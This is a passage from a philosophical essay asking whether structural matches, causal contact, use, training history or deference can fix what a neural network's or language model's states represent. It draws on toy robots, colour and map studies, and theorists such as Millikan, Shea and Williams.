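| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

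The two Othello models had performed similarly on the older tests. The Manhattan models almost always produced a legal next turn, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection from their states more than 90% of the time. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has the structure of the city, and a model must have that structure before we can ask which city the structure describes.

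The Othello model trained on artificial games comes close to recovering its automaton. Suppose a Manhattan model did equally well. Its tokens include eight compass directions and a label for each intersection. If we swap east and west in every direction and reflect the street plan, all the routes remain valid, so the model describes a mirror image of Manhattan just as well as the real one. If we know that "E" means east, we can rule out the mirror image.

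Vafa and colleagues supplied this kind of knowledge themselves when they drew the maps implied by their models' routes. They placed the real intersections at their true latitudes and longitudes, and used the models' output only to decide which streets to draw between them. This was sensible, since they wanted to compare the streets with those of New York. But the drawings show Manhattan because the researchers had already matched the labels to places in the city.

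## Can an irregular structure pick out its own target?

The week has 42 relabelings because it is regular, and nothing in weekday arithmetic distinguishes Monday from any other day. Most domains are less regular. In Manhattan, for example, Broadway cuts across the grid at an angle, and no two neighbourhoods have quite the same streets. Someone who thinks structure can fix a target may therefore reply that the argument has relied on convenient examples. If a network captures enough of an irregular domain, perhaps only one interpretation map fits and no anchor is needed.

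The reply is correct about which item in a domain goes with which internal state. It fails for the choice of the domain itself.

### One mapping onto each domain

Mathematicians call a structure rigid if its only automorphism is the identity, which leaves everything in place. Suppose a circuit receives the codes of two places, each a number from 0 to 6, and outputs 1 if a road joins them directly. If the places are seven villages on a ring road, each has two neighbours. Of the 5,040 permutations of the codes, 14 leave the circuit's rule unchanged, so this structure is not rigid. These 14 are the same rotations and reflections that kept neighbouring weekdays together.

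Now suppose the seven places are a crossroads and six villages. Three dead-end roads leave the crossroads. One passes through a single village, another through two and the last through three. A relabeling that preserves which places are joined must leave the crossroads fixed, because no other place has three neighbours. It can't exchange the roads, which have different numbers of villages, or reorder the villages along a road, so it must be the identity. A researcher who knows that the circuit is about these places and their roads can therefore work out from its rule which code stands for which village. She doesn't need to know the output code either, because roads join only 6 of the 21 pairs, so the rarer answer must mean "joined".

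A rigid structure has at most one exact mapping onto any given domain. To see why, suppose f and g are both isomorphisms from a rigid structure S onto a domain D. Applying f and then undoing g takes S to D and back, so g⁻¹ ∘ f is an automorphism of S. The only automorphism of a rigid structure is the identity, so f and g are the same mapping. The ring of villages, which is not rigid, has either 14 exact mappings onto a given domain or none.

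Rigidity depends on the relations a network uses, so an irregular world doesn't guarantee it. Smiling and frowning remain interchangeable in the equality circuit, however much real faces differ.

### A second domain with the same shape

The proof keeps the domain D fixed, but a different domain can have the same structure. Suppose a guidebook mentions two of the seven places in the same sentence exactly when a road joins them. The place names, connected by shared sentences, then have the same structure as the places, connected by roads. The circuit's codes have exactly one structure-preserving mapping onto the places and exactly one onto the names, so rigidity gives no reason to prefer either.

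Seven kitchen objects would also fit the structure if we defined a relation by listing suitable pairs of them, as in Newman's objection. But sharing a sentence is an ordinary relation that nobody has to invent, and for a system that only receives text, it may even seem the more natural candidate. The earlier proof about interchange interventions doesn't depend on the structure being regular, so the places and their names get the same scores.

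### Colour words and colours

Colour is a good test of whether text gives a network an irregular structure that matches the world. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so rotating the colour wheel does not preserve all the similarities between colours.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. They kept the 18 most common terms and gave each one the average position of its samples in CIELAB, a space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then ran three language models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on hundreds of sentences per term, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the models' internal states.

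Abdou and colleagues' first measure compares two rankings of how similar the colours are, one from the model and one from CIELAB. For BERT's best layer on these sentences, the rank correlation was 0.24, so the rankings put about 62% of comparisons in the same order, where unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. When they shuffled the colours at random, no significant correlation remained. For their second measure, they fitted a linear map from the model's states to CIELAB positions. In BERT's best layer, this map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours.

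These results come from models that are tiny by current standards, though larger versions of BERT already matched colour space better than smaller ones. They show a real but loose match, and don't show that the correct pairing of words and colours is the only one that fits. The researchers supplied that pairing. A random shuffle moves most of the colours, so beating random shuffles is only weak evidence against rival pairings that swap only two similar colours. Abdou and colleagues consider a complete isomorphism unlikely.

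They also tried the linear map on plain counts of which words occur near each colour term, and it still explained 70 to 72 points more than the shuffled version. Text therefore already contains much of the structure of colour space, as the guidebook contains the structure of the roads.

### Rotated and scrambled worlds

In another early experiment, *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, could connect words to a small world after a few examples. For compass directions, each example was a grid of zeros with a single 1, labelled "northeast" if the 1 was in the top right corner. For colours, each example was a colour's name with its red, green and blue values. The examples covered only part of each domain. For instance, the model saw north, east and northeast, then had to name south, west and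 southwest.

Patel and Pavlick also built rotated worlds, in which every label moved by the same angle, so that "north" might label the grids that normally show east. For the spatial words, they swapped opposites such as "left" and "right". In a scrambled world, they assigned the labels at random. The table gives the share of new cases that GPT-3 named correctly on its first attempt.

| Domain | True world | Rotated worlds | Scrambled world | Guessing among the domain's words |
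|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Four smaller GPT-2 models scored between 0.06 and 0.14 in the true worlds.

Patel and Pavlick introduced the rotated worlds to check that GPT-3 wasn't just recalling pairs of labels and grids from its training text. The similar scores suggest that it had learned how the words relate to each other. But GPT-3 did about as well when "north" meant east as when it meant north, which shows that those relations do little to determine which direction each word refers to. The examples in the prompt determined that instead.

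This is unsurprising for the compass, because a quarter turn is an automorphism of the eight directions. The 367 colours are more instructive because they are spread unevenly. Rotating them still produces a second set of points with the same distances between them, and GPT-3 adapted to this second set almost as well as to the first.

### Matching two systems without examples

If a structure is irregular enough, it should be possible to match it to a given domain without anchors. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested whether the information needed for such a match exists. They built one set of vectors from text, another from the labels of about 9 million images, and a third from the labels of about 2 million sound clips. In each set, concepts that tend to occur together, such as "rabbit" and "grass", have similar vectors.

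A matching pairs every concept in one set with a concept in another. Roads and Love scored each matching by how well the similarities between concepts in one set agreed with the similarities between their counterparts in the other, then checked whether more accurate matchings scored higher. For text and images, whether they did depended on the number of concepts.

| Number of concepts | Correlation between a matching's score and its accuracy |
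|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Each concept's pattern of similarities to the others becomes more distinctive as the number of concepts grows. Two concepts have only one similarity between them, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Similarities also cannot distinguish the concepts in a larger set if every pair is equally similar, because every permutation of the set is then an automorphism.

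Real data are noisy, however, so a wrong matching can score higher than the right one even if the underlying structure is rigid. Roads and Love measured this risk on a scale where 1 means no wrong matching beats the right one and 0 means all of them do. Text and images scored 0.50 with 10 concepts and 0.945 with 59. Adding the sound clips raised these figures to 0.61 and 0.954. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered a perfect matching's score by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument. A little noise could therefore hide a swap within a group.

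Roads and Love only scored matchings whose accuracy they already knew, and left the search for the best one to later work. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a method that does find a mapping. It learns to translate one text-embedding model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. In two of its tests, the translated vector was closest to the correct text's vector 99% and 95% of the time, while two simpler methods scored 0%.

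This is strong evidence that such spaces are irregular enough to have only one good mapping between them in practice. But vec2vec starts with two given sets of vectors, and both models encode text. A vector for "the rabbit ate the grass" could be about the sentence or about the rabbit, and the translation would be equally accurate either way.

### How text acquires the shape of the world

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from the statistics of text. They start with simple models that learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur together. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

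log(P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The quantity is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose that for months it depends only on how far apart they are in the year. If we write the values in a 12-by-12 table, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a table are sine and cosine waves. Since nearby months occur together most often, the slowest wave dominates and places month m at

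(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

apart from an overall scale. These points form a circle in calendar order. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found good agreement between these predictions and both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of language models.

They then deleted all the counts of two months occurring together and computed the vectors again. The months, excluding May because the word has other uses, still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words carry information about the season. "Ski" goes with December more than with August, while "beach" does the opposite. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words did not help.

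Words like "ski" and "beach" also make the structure less regular. If we swap the winter and summer months but leave "ski" and "beach" alone, the relabeled months no longer fit the counts. A language model that learns how months relate to these words may therefore allow far fewer relabelings than weekday arithmetic does. But the word "December" is related to the word "ski" in the same way that the month is related to skiing, so the words remain a second domain that fits the structure.

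The US states are irregularly spaced. Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns to expect for the 48 contiguous states if the chance of two state names occurring together depended only on the distance between the states. They found similar broad patterns in word vectors and in a language model. If the match were exact, only one pairing of vectors with states would fit the distances.

But the theory uses only distances, so text about a mirror image of America would have the same statistics, just as the mirror image of Manhattan had the same valid routes. Each vector would still correspond to exactly one state in each country, and the distances would not determine which country the vectors were about.

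Training can favour some structures over others. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) consider data generated by hidden variables. Observations alone can't identify these variables, because we can always transform them into others that fit the data equally well. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network can still recover them, up to a simple transformation, if it learns many suitable tasks and is biased towards simple functions. On a single task, the simplest solution may not use the hidden variables.

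This result makes it more plausible that a network finds the right structure. It leaves the choice of domain open, because the hidden variables in the proof are strings of +1 and −1, which could stand for either expressions or arrows.

### Søgaard's case for meaning from text

The computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard has used such structural matches to argue that language models can connect words to the world. He is responding to a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands communicate through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually replies in place of one of them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't know what "coconut" means, because it has never had anything to link the word to coconuts.

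Søgaard answers that the link may be recoverable from structure. The vectors a model learns from text are similar in shape to representations of the things the text describes. If the similarity is close enough, we can find the mapping with few labelled examples or none. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), which Søgaard co-wrote, tests the premise by comparing language models with fourteen vision models. Within each family of language models, the larger models' vector spaces were closer in shape to those of the vision models. The paper argues that a simple linear map between such spaces would then be enough to establish what words refer to.

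This is a good answer to anyone who thinks text contains too little information to match words with things. If someone gave the octopus a large collection of photographs, it could perhaps work out which ones show coconuts. But the person who hands over the photographs has already chosen the domain. Until someone chooses a domain, the structure the octopus has learned fits the messages as well as it fits the islands.

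In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) raises the same problem for colour. A language model may rely on a match between its states and the statistics of colour words. Its states could then match the colours themselves only because the statistics happen to mirror the colours. The word counts of Abdou and colleagues and the theory of Karkada and colleagues both make this a serious possibility. Williams argues that a match can settle what the model represents only if it helps explain the model's success at its task, which leaves open whether language models can represent colours.

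A supporter of Søgaard can reply that the match between text and world is no coincidence. Roads and Love describe text, images and sounds as different views of one underlying reality, and Goodfire argues that all training data is "downstream of our heavily structured reality". This probably explains why the shapes agree, but it appeals to what caused the text, not to its shape. An alignment method would work just as well on two domains that had the same shape by accident.

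### Do converging models converge on a target?

The dispute has recently moved from single models to comparisons between models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models become more alike as they grow because they all approximate the same reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave models the same inputs, recorded which inputs each model represented as similar, and measured how much the models agreed. Agreement rose with size and performance, even between image models and text models.

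Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that such agreement doesn't establish what the models represent. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, and it always responds to the pattern of light that a dog reflects. We can't tell from its causes alone whether it represents dogs, the broader category "dog or badly lit horse", or patterns of light. Two models could share all these responses and agree perfectly, and we still wouldn't know what either represents.

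The point also follows from the definition of an isomorphism. If the states of two models are isomorphic, any domain isomorphic to one model's states is also isomorphic to the other's. Adding a second model therefore does not rule out any domain that exactly matched the first.

Some of the measured agreement may not be real. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) prove that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches, so agreement can appear to grow with size even if the models have no more in common. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though a more modest agreement about local structure remained.

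That weakens an argument from irregular structure, which needs a real match, but local agreement could still be informative. In the crossroads example, knowing only which places are neighbours is enough for a unique mapping. The vec2vec results are also hard to explain as an accident, because they concern individual texts and not an overall similarity score. Better measurements could therefore answer Gröger and colleagues' doubt, but not Landau and Keren's objection, which applies even to models that agree perfectly.

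## Which connection to the environment could fix a target?

If the shape of a network's states can't determine its domain, the network's connections to its surroundings might. Imagine two robots, A and B, each in the middle of its own square room. On every run, a lamp lights up in one corner and a loudspeaker beeps up to three times. The robot has to drive to its charger, which is as many corners clockwise from the lamp as there were beeps.

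Number the corners clockwise from 0 in the north-east, so that the south-east is 1, the south-west 2 and the north-west 3. Both robots contain the same small network. It receives a code L for the lamp's corner and the number k of beeps, computes

G = L + k (modulo 4),

and passes G to the motors as a command. This is weekday arithmetic for a week of four days.

In robot A, the camera sends each corner's own number, and command G drives the robot to corner G. Robot B's camera and motors are both wired to use numbers shifted by a quarter-turn, so 0 means south-east, 1 south-west, 2 north-west and 3 north-east. Both robots always face north, so the shift comes from B's wiring rather than its orientation. Suppose the lamp is in the south-east and the loudspeaker beeps twice, which puts the charger in the north-west.

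| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the lamp's corner | L = 1 | L = 0 |
| Number of beeps | k = 2 | k = 2 |
| Internal state and command | G = 3 | G = 2 |
| Corner the robot drives to | north-west | north-west |

B, like A, always reaches its charger. Let f map each corner to the next one clockwise. B's camera applies the reverse of f before it codes the lamp's corner, and B's motors apply f to the command. If π is A's rule for choosing a destination from the lamp's corner, B follows f ∘ π ∘ f⁻¹. This equals π for any number of beeps, because moving the lamp one corner clockwise also moves the charger one corner clockwise. A less symmetrical task would reveal the rewiring. If the charger were always in the north-east, a network that always sent command 0 would succeed in A and fail in B.

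A researcher who looks only at the two networks finds no difference between them. Both compute the same G on all 16 inputs, and every interchange intervention produces the same command in both. But G = 2 corresponds to a charger in the south-west for robot A and in the north-west for robot B. If she forces G = 2 into both networks, A drives south-west and B drives north-west, which she can see only by looking at the rooms.

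Even if we know what the beeps mean, the arithmetic allows four readings of the corner codes, one for each rotation of the room. The robots differ only in their wiring, so only the wiring, or something that depends on it, can select different readings for A and B. We also want to know why G should be about the charger's corner rather than the pattern of light on the camera's sensor.

### Causal contact

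The oldest proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this tradition to explain why probes are relevant to what language models represent. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, present the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, in which a state R indicates a condition C if the probability of C given R is 1, or close to it. G = 2 occurs only when the charger is in the south-west for robot A, and only when it is in the north-west for robot B. Indication therefore selects the right rotation for each robot, and it selects faces over arrows if the camera is pointing at faces.

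A recent definition from AI research builds this connection in. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a world W and an observation function α, such as a camera, that turns states of the world into inputs. Write f₁ for the part of the network up to some layer, g for a simple map that reads that layer, and M for the simplified description that g produces. The layer contains a world model if there is also a simple function φ from W to M such that

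φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In their example, a network controls a robot vacuum cleaner, W is the living room, and M is the robot's state on a floor plan. We can get the floor plan by applying φ, which simplifies the room directly, or by filming the room, running the network and reading the layer. The definition requires both routes to give the same result.

Our two robots share f₁ and g but differ in α, so they also differ in φ. Under this definition, identical networks can contain different models of the world. This is impossible under any definition that considers nothing beyond the network's inputs.

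The researcher still chooses W, because Li and colleagues accept any object on which we can define a function. W could be the room, the light entering the lens, or the image on the sensor, each with its own α, and the equation can hold for all of them. The same ambiguity appears in one of their own examples. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed its value, the network wrote text of the corresponding kind. Li and colleagues let W include the writers and their emotions, and describe the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind. But they take φ from human labels, and people who label reviews see only the text. The equation would also hold if W contained reviews but no writers.

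A causal theory also needs to allow for error, which raises Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a mirror in robot A's room sometimes makes the camera report the wrong corner. G = 2 then indicates with certainty only that the charger is in the south-west or the mirror has caused a false reading, and a state with that content is never mistaken. The standard example is a cell in a frog's visual system that fires at both flies and small pellets.

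Dretske replied that a state represents what it was recruited to indicate. Natural selection connected the frog's cell to its tongue because the cell's firing correlated with flies, so firing at a pellet is an error. The reply is plausible, but it relies on the cell's history and its effect on behaviour as well as on causal contact.

It is harder to say which link in the causal chain is the target. The light, the image on the sensor and the voltage in the cable all come between the lamp and the network, and the later links usually predict L more reliably. The voltage at the network's end of the cable is the same in A and B whenever L is the same. If that voltage is the target, the two robots represent the same thing after all.

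The case for the corner is stronger when several routes lead to one state. Suppose the charger also hums, and a microphone can set G = 2 when the hum comes from the south-west. The corner is then common to both routes, while no single image or sound is. But "this image or that hum" is also common to both, and to exclude it we need a further criterion, such as Lewis's preference for natural properties.

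A model trained only on text has a less direct and weaker connection to its environment. Williams considers the suggestion that a model's states correlate with occurrences of the word "coconut", which in turn correlate with coconuts. He sees a serious obstacle, because people often write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional.

A third robot shows why the input side alone can't fix a target. Robot C has B's camera wiring and A's motor wiring, and it always stops one corner short of its charger. Its state G = 2 occurs when the charger is in the north-west but sends the robot to the south-west. We could say that G represents the charger correctly and the motors are at fault, or that G has the meaning the motors give it and the camera is at fault. Indication favours the first description but gives no reason to ignore the motors.

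### Intended application

In a 1996 book, Robert Cummins distinguishes what a structure matches from what it is for. According to Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Cummins holds that a structure equally represents everything isomorphic to it. Its target is whatever it is supposed to match on a particular occasion.

Cummins's main example is a chess program that builds an internal copy of a board position. If the program needs the current position at that step, the current position is the target, and a copy that matches some other position is an error. At another step the same structure could have a different target, such as the last position but one. Cummins explains "supposed to" by function, for example by what natural selection favoured a mechanism for doing, and doesn't assume that a program literally intends anything.

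Bartels (2006) makes a similar distinction in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*. A structure-preserving mapping determines what a representation could be about, and a causal or intentional mechanism determines what it is actually about. On both accounts, many things match the equality circuit, and something other than the match determines whether the circuit is about faces or arrows.

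Millikan objects that whether a structure is correct depends on a rule for reading it, as well as on the structure and its target. A structure matches a chess position only under some such rule, and under a suitable rule it matches any position at all. The rule she adds is the one that the consumer, the part of the system that uses the structure, was designed to apply. She finds it peculiar that Cummins, on her reading, counts a structure as correct even if it is "upside down" for its user, so that the user can't act on it.

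The robot example supports her view. Suppose both networks have the same target, the corner where the charger stands. The state G = 2 also has the same structure in both, but it is correct in A when the charger is in the south-west and in B when the charger is in the north-west. Cummins could make the code part of the purpose, so that G is supposed to match the charger's corner in the code the motors use. His account would then hardly differ from Millikan's, and she argues that much of the remaining difference is in vocabulary.

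We must also ask whose purpose counts when engineers build the system. Suppose a company makes the equality network for comparing arrows but mistakenly ships it with a camera that only records faces. The designers' intention alone is a poor reason to say that B2 is about arrows. If the network's function matters instead, we need to know what gives a network a function.

### Exploited correspondence

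On Millikan's theory, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer, and its content depends on how the consumer's responses led to success in the past. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks whether isomorphism contributes anything to this theory. His example is the dance a honeybee uses to direct others to nectar, and he invents numbers for how the waggles could correspond to distance.

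| Waggles | Distance in a regular code | Distance in an irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

The regular code follows a simple rule, 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, but both codes are isomorphisms. If the watching bees fly 100 metres after three waggles, and this has helped the colony to survive because nectar was there, three waggles mean 100 metres. If they had flown 60 metres and found nectar often enough, three waggles would have meant 60 metres. The bees' successful responses select the mapping. Shea concludes that the isomorphism results from the content and is not its source.

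For the robots, the motors correspond to the watching bees. Command 2 has led A to chargers in the south-west and B to chargers in the north-west, so the account selects one rotation for each. It also avoids an arbitrary choice about robot C, which has never reached a charger and so has no record of success that could give G = 2 a content.

In other cases, Shea thinks, a system does use the structure itself. Someone who chooses the shortest route by tracing routes on a map of Oxford relies on a relation between points on paper that matches the relation between places in the city. This requires that the user can detect the relation among the representations and respond to it, and that the matching items in the world affect whether the user succeeds. Shea (2014) argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that isomorphisms of this restricted kind can help to determine content.

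The robots use structure in this way, unlike the bees, which would do equally well with the irregular code. Suppose an engineer scrambles the camera's codes by a permutation s and makes the motors undo it. The robot then drives to corner s⁻¹(s(L) + k), which is the charger's corner for every L and k only if s(L + k) = s(L) + k. As with the weekdays once the offsets are known, only the rotations meet this condition. The network's success therefore depends on codes that follow the order of the corners around the room. All four rotations follow that order, so we still need the actual wiring to choose among them.

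Williams divides the question of exploitation into two parts, and the division shows the limits of what patching can establish. Causal sensitivity means that later processing depends on the internal structure. For example, slight differences in the colour of neurons might happen to match something in the world, but no process in the brain responds to them. Success relevance means that the system does better at its task when its internal structure corresponds more closely to the structure in the world. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but even if the brain uses the distances between its states, the asteroids don't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

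Interventions can establish causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that language models add when they answer "Warsaw" to a question about the capital of Poland. Adding the same vector in other prompts led from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is only partly understood, but where it works, the answer depends on a particular relation between states. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, similarly requires that some operation in the network use the relation between two vehicles. He argues that attention heads, which compare activations at different positions in a transformer, meet this requirement, and that recurrent networks don't, because they have no operation that computes such comparisons.

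Patching can't establish success relevance, because interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the command the network sends, while the success of that command depends on the room. Suppose the charger is in the north-west and a researcher copies G = 2 into robot A from another run. The network sends command 2, as the causal model predicts, so the intervention counts as a match even though the robot drives to the south-west and misses its charger.

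### Does structure make a target more determinate?

Nirshberg and Shapiro deny that resemblance makes content more determinate, which is the reason some philosophers give for preferring structural representations to indicators. A map of Madison may also match Waterbury, and a coarse enough map might match an amusement park or an office floor plan. The curvature of a thermostat's metal strip changes with temperature, but it might also mirror changes in pressure. Someone who bases content on resemblance can either accept that the map represents all of these places or appeal to how people use the map. In the second case, use selects the target, as it does for the frog's cell.

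Nirshberg and Shapiro also argue that indicators are structural representations of the simplest kind. They describe a scale whose spring gets one centimetre longer for each added gram and stays still in between. A coarser spring moves only every two grams, another every four, and so on, up to one that moves only at 100 kilograms. That last spring is a detector for heavy objects. Every spring in the series matches changes in weight, though each does so more coarsely than the one before.

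A supporter of resemblance can reply that use determines the domain, and structure determines which item in it each state represents. Gerard O'Brien, whom Nirshberg and Shapiro discuss, holds that a system's dispositions to behave tie its representations to a domain. In the thermostat, they would tie the strip to the temperature of the room, and resemblance would then determine which temperature each curvature represents. This division works for the crossroads and its six villages, where only one mapping onto the places preserves the roads. It fails for the robots because, even after we know that G is about corners, resemblance allows all four rotations, so use has to determine the corner as well as the domain. Nirshberg and Shapiro are right that structure doesn't determine the domain, but how much it determines within the domain depends on how irregular the domain is.

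### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into a test for language models. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explains, her original question was when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. She sets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
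- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

This works well for grammatical number because the property belongs to the sentence that the model receives, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between the sentence and something further along a causal chain. For the charger's corner, information and use both depend on which property the researcher chooses, and the image on the sensor could also meet the criteria.

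Later work drops misrepresentation as a criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* calls it redundant for its own account of belief. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so tests for whether a state represents at all need not include the possibility of error. Error may be unnecessary for deciding whether G represents something, but it is the most useful of the three criteria for deciding what G represents. When the charger is in the north-west, G = 2 is wrong in robot A and right in robot B, so anyone who says what G represents also has to say when it is wrong.

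Harding tests for use by intervening on the activations and checking whether the system performs worse on some measure, which someone has to choose. According to Williams, she is content to stipulate the task, whereas he wants a task that the system has regardless of what researchers think. He looks for one in the system's history.

### Selection and training

Williams follows Shea's later book (2018), in which an outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour in the past. They can do this through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by helping the individual survive. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but frogs kept this habit because those things were usually flies, or usually food. So the frog fails when it catches a pellet, even if the pellet is small, black and in the air.

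For a language model, the corresponding history is its training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual one. This does not reward a true continuation if people usually write a false one. Many models are then trained further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns their preferences, and its scores guide the training. Williams argues that if the people judge whether answers are honest and helpful, the meaning of the answers is one cause of what the model learns to do.

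He illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while, most people don't hear about the move and still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it also continues to answer "Warsaw". That answer is now a failure if the model's task is to give the right capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write. The weights and every patching result are the same in both cases.

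This identifies the task of the whole system, but not the target of each internal state. A model trained only to predict text might use the real pairing of countries with capitals as an intermediate step. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and then adjust for the writer's likely errors. Or it might rely only on which names occur together. Williams holds that both are possible, and that human feedback makes a model more likely, though not certain, to develop states whose function is to match the world.

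Human feedback raises the problem of the causal chain again, because it rewards answers that people judge to be correct. In Williams's example, someone who hadn't heard about the move would reward "Warsaw". The reward model adds another link, since it scores answers by whatever textual features it has learned to associate with people's approval. We could therefore describe the task as giving true answers, answers that people believe, or answers that the reward model scores highly. A defender can reply that truth explains most of people's approval, much as food explains why frogs survive by snapping at small black things. The strength of this reply depends on the people and the questions. It is convincing for familiar capitals, but much less so for questions that nobody involved can check.

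History can also conflict with present use. Suppose engineers trained the network in robot A and then copied it into B. Until then, G = 2 had always gone with chargers in the south-west. If history fixes the target, then when B drives to a charger in the north-west, the camera's input to the network is wrong, the motors carry out the network's command incorrectly, and the two errors cancel. This is a strange way to describe a robot that always reaches its charger. Shea's broader notion of history helps, because B stays charged by reaching chargers and so starts to build its own history. But the target then changes over time, and the account gives no obvious point at which the change happens.

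The best-known objection to historical accounts is Swampman. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and turns it, by coincidence, into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. It has no past, so on a historical account its states are not yet about anything, although it behaves exactly as Davidson would. The same problem could arise for a network if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained model.

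Davidson accepted that Swampman has no thoughts, and Millikan accepts this kind of conclusion too, because she holds that nothing has a function without the right history. Others tie function to what a system's parts now contribute to its goals, so Swampman's states can have content from the start. They need a way to distinguish a goal from a merely frequent effect without relying on history. On Shea's account, Swampman starts without content but acquires it as some of his actions turn out well and he repeats them. I don't think the Swampman objection is a reason to ignore training history when a system has one.

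### Deference to other speakers

A person can refer to things she couldn't recognise. Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he shared it with a community in which some people could tell the two apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Perhaps a language model's words refer in the same way, because the model learned them from people whose use of them was connected to the world.

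This connection can distinguish cases that the others have trouble distinguishing. For example, a model of weekday arithmetic from the imaginary country with shifted weekday names has the same weights as one trained here, and neither has a camera. If words keep the reference they have in the community they come from, "Wednesday" means Thursday when the foreign model produces it. Deference also connects the word "coconut" directly to coconuts, even when no coconut is nearby as someone writes it.

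The usual objection is that deference requires an intention. Putnam intended to use "elm" as other English speakers do, but it isn't clear that a language model intends anything. One reply is that words can refer even if whatever produces them has no such intention. A recorded announcement about the train to Leeds is about Leeds, although the loudspeaker intends nothing. This example shows that the words can refer, but they get their meaning from the people who recorded the announcement, which gives us no reason to look for a representation of Leeds inside the loudspeaker.

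Deference is therefore more useful for a model's answers than for its internal states. People share the word "February", but they don't share a practice of using the state in layer 18 of a Llama model. The state also can't simply inherit the meaning of the word it produces, because the same state can lead to "14" in another prompt. Deference can't fix a target for the two robots either, because they use no words.

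### Whose question is it?

These accounts all assume that there is one correct target. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a more modest view of content, in which a computational explanation of a mental capacity describes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. She treats the claim that a state represents an edge or a corner as a gloss that connects this explanation to the question we wanted to answer.

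The view fits much of what people say about the robots. An engineer repairing the camera asks which image goes with L = 0. The owner asks which corner the robot is heading for, and someone debugging the network needs only the number. Each can describe the same run in terms of a different link in the causal chain without being wrong about how the robot works. People have argued for decades about whether the frog's cell represents flies, food or small dark things, and it is reasonable to suspect that nothing further decides between these answers. Harding comes close to this view by stipulating the task.

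Bechtel (2016) replies, drawing on research into how animals navigate, that neuroscientists try to identify the representations in the brain and learn how it constructs and uses them, rather than treating representations as mere glosses. He is right about the practice, and treating certain cells in a rat's brain as representing places has guided much research. But a description can guide research without being the only correct one. Scientists who say that a cell represents a place may not have ruled out that it represents the pattern of sights and smells the rat finds there.

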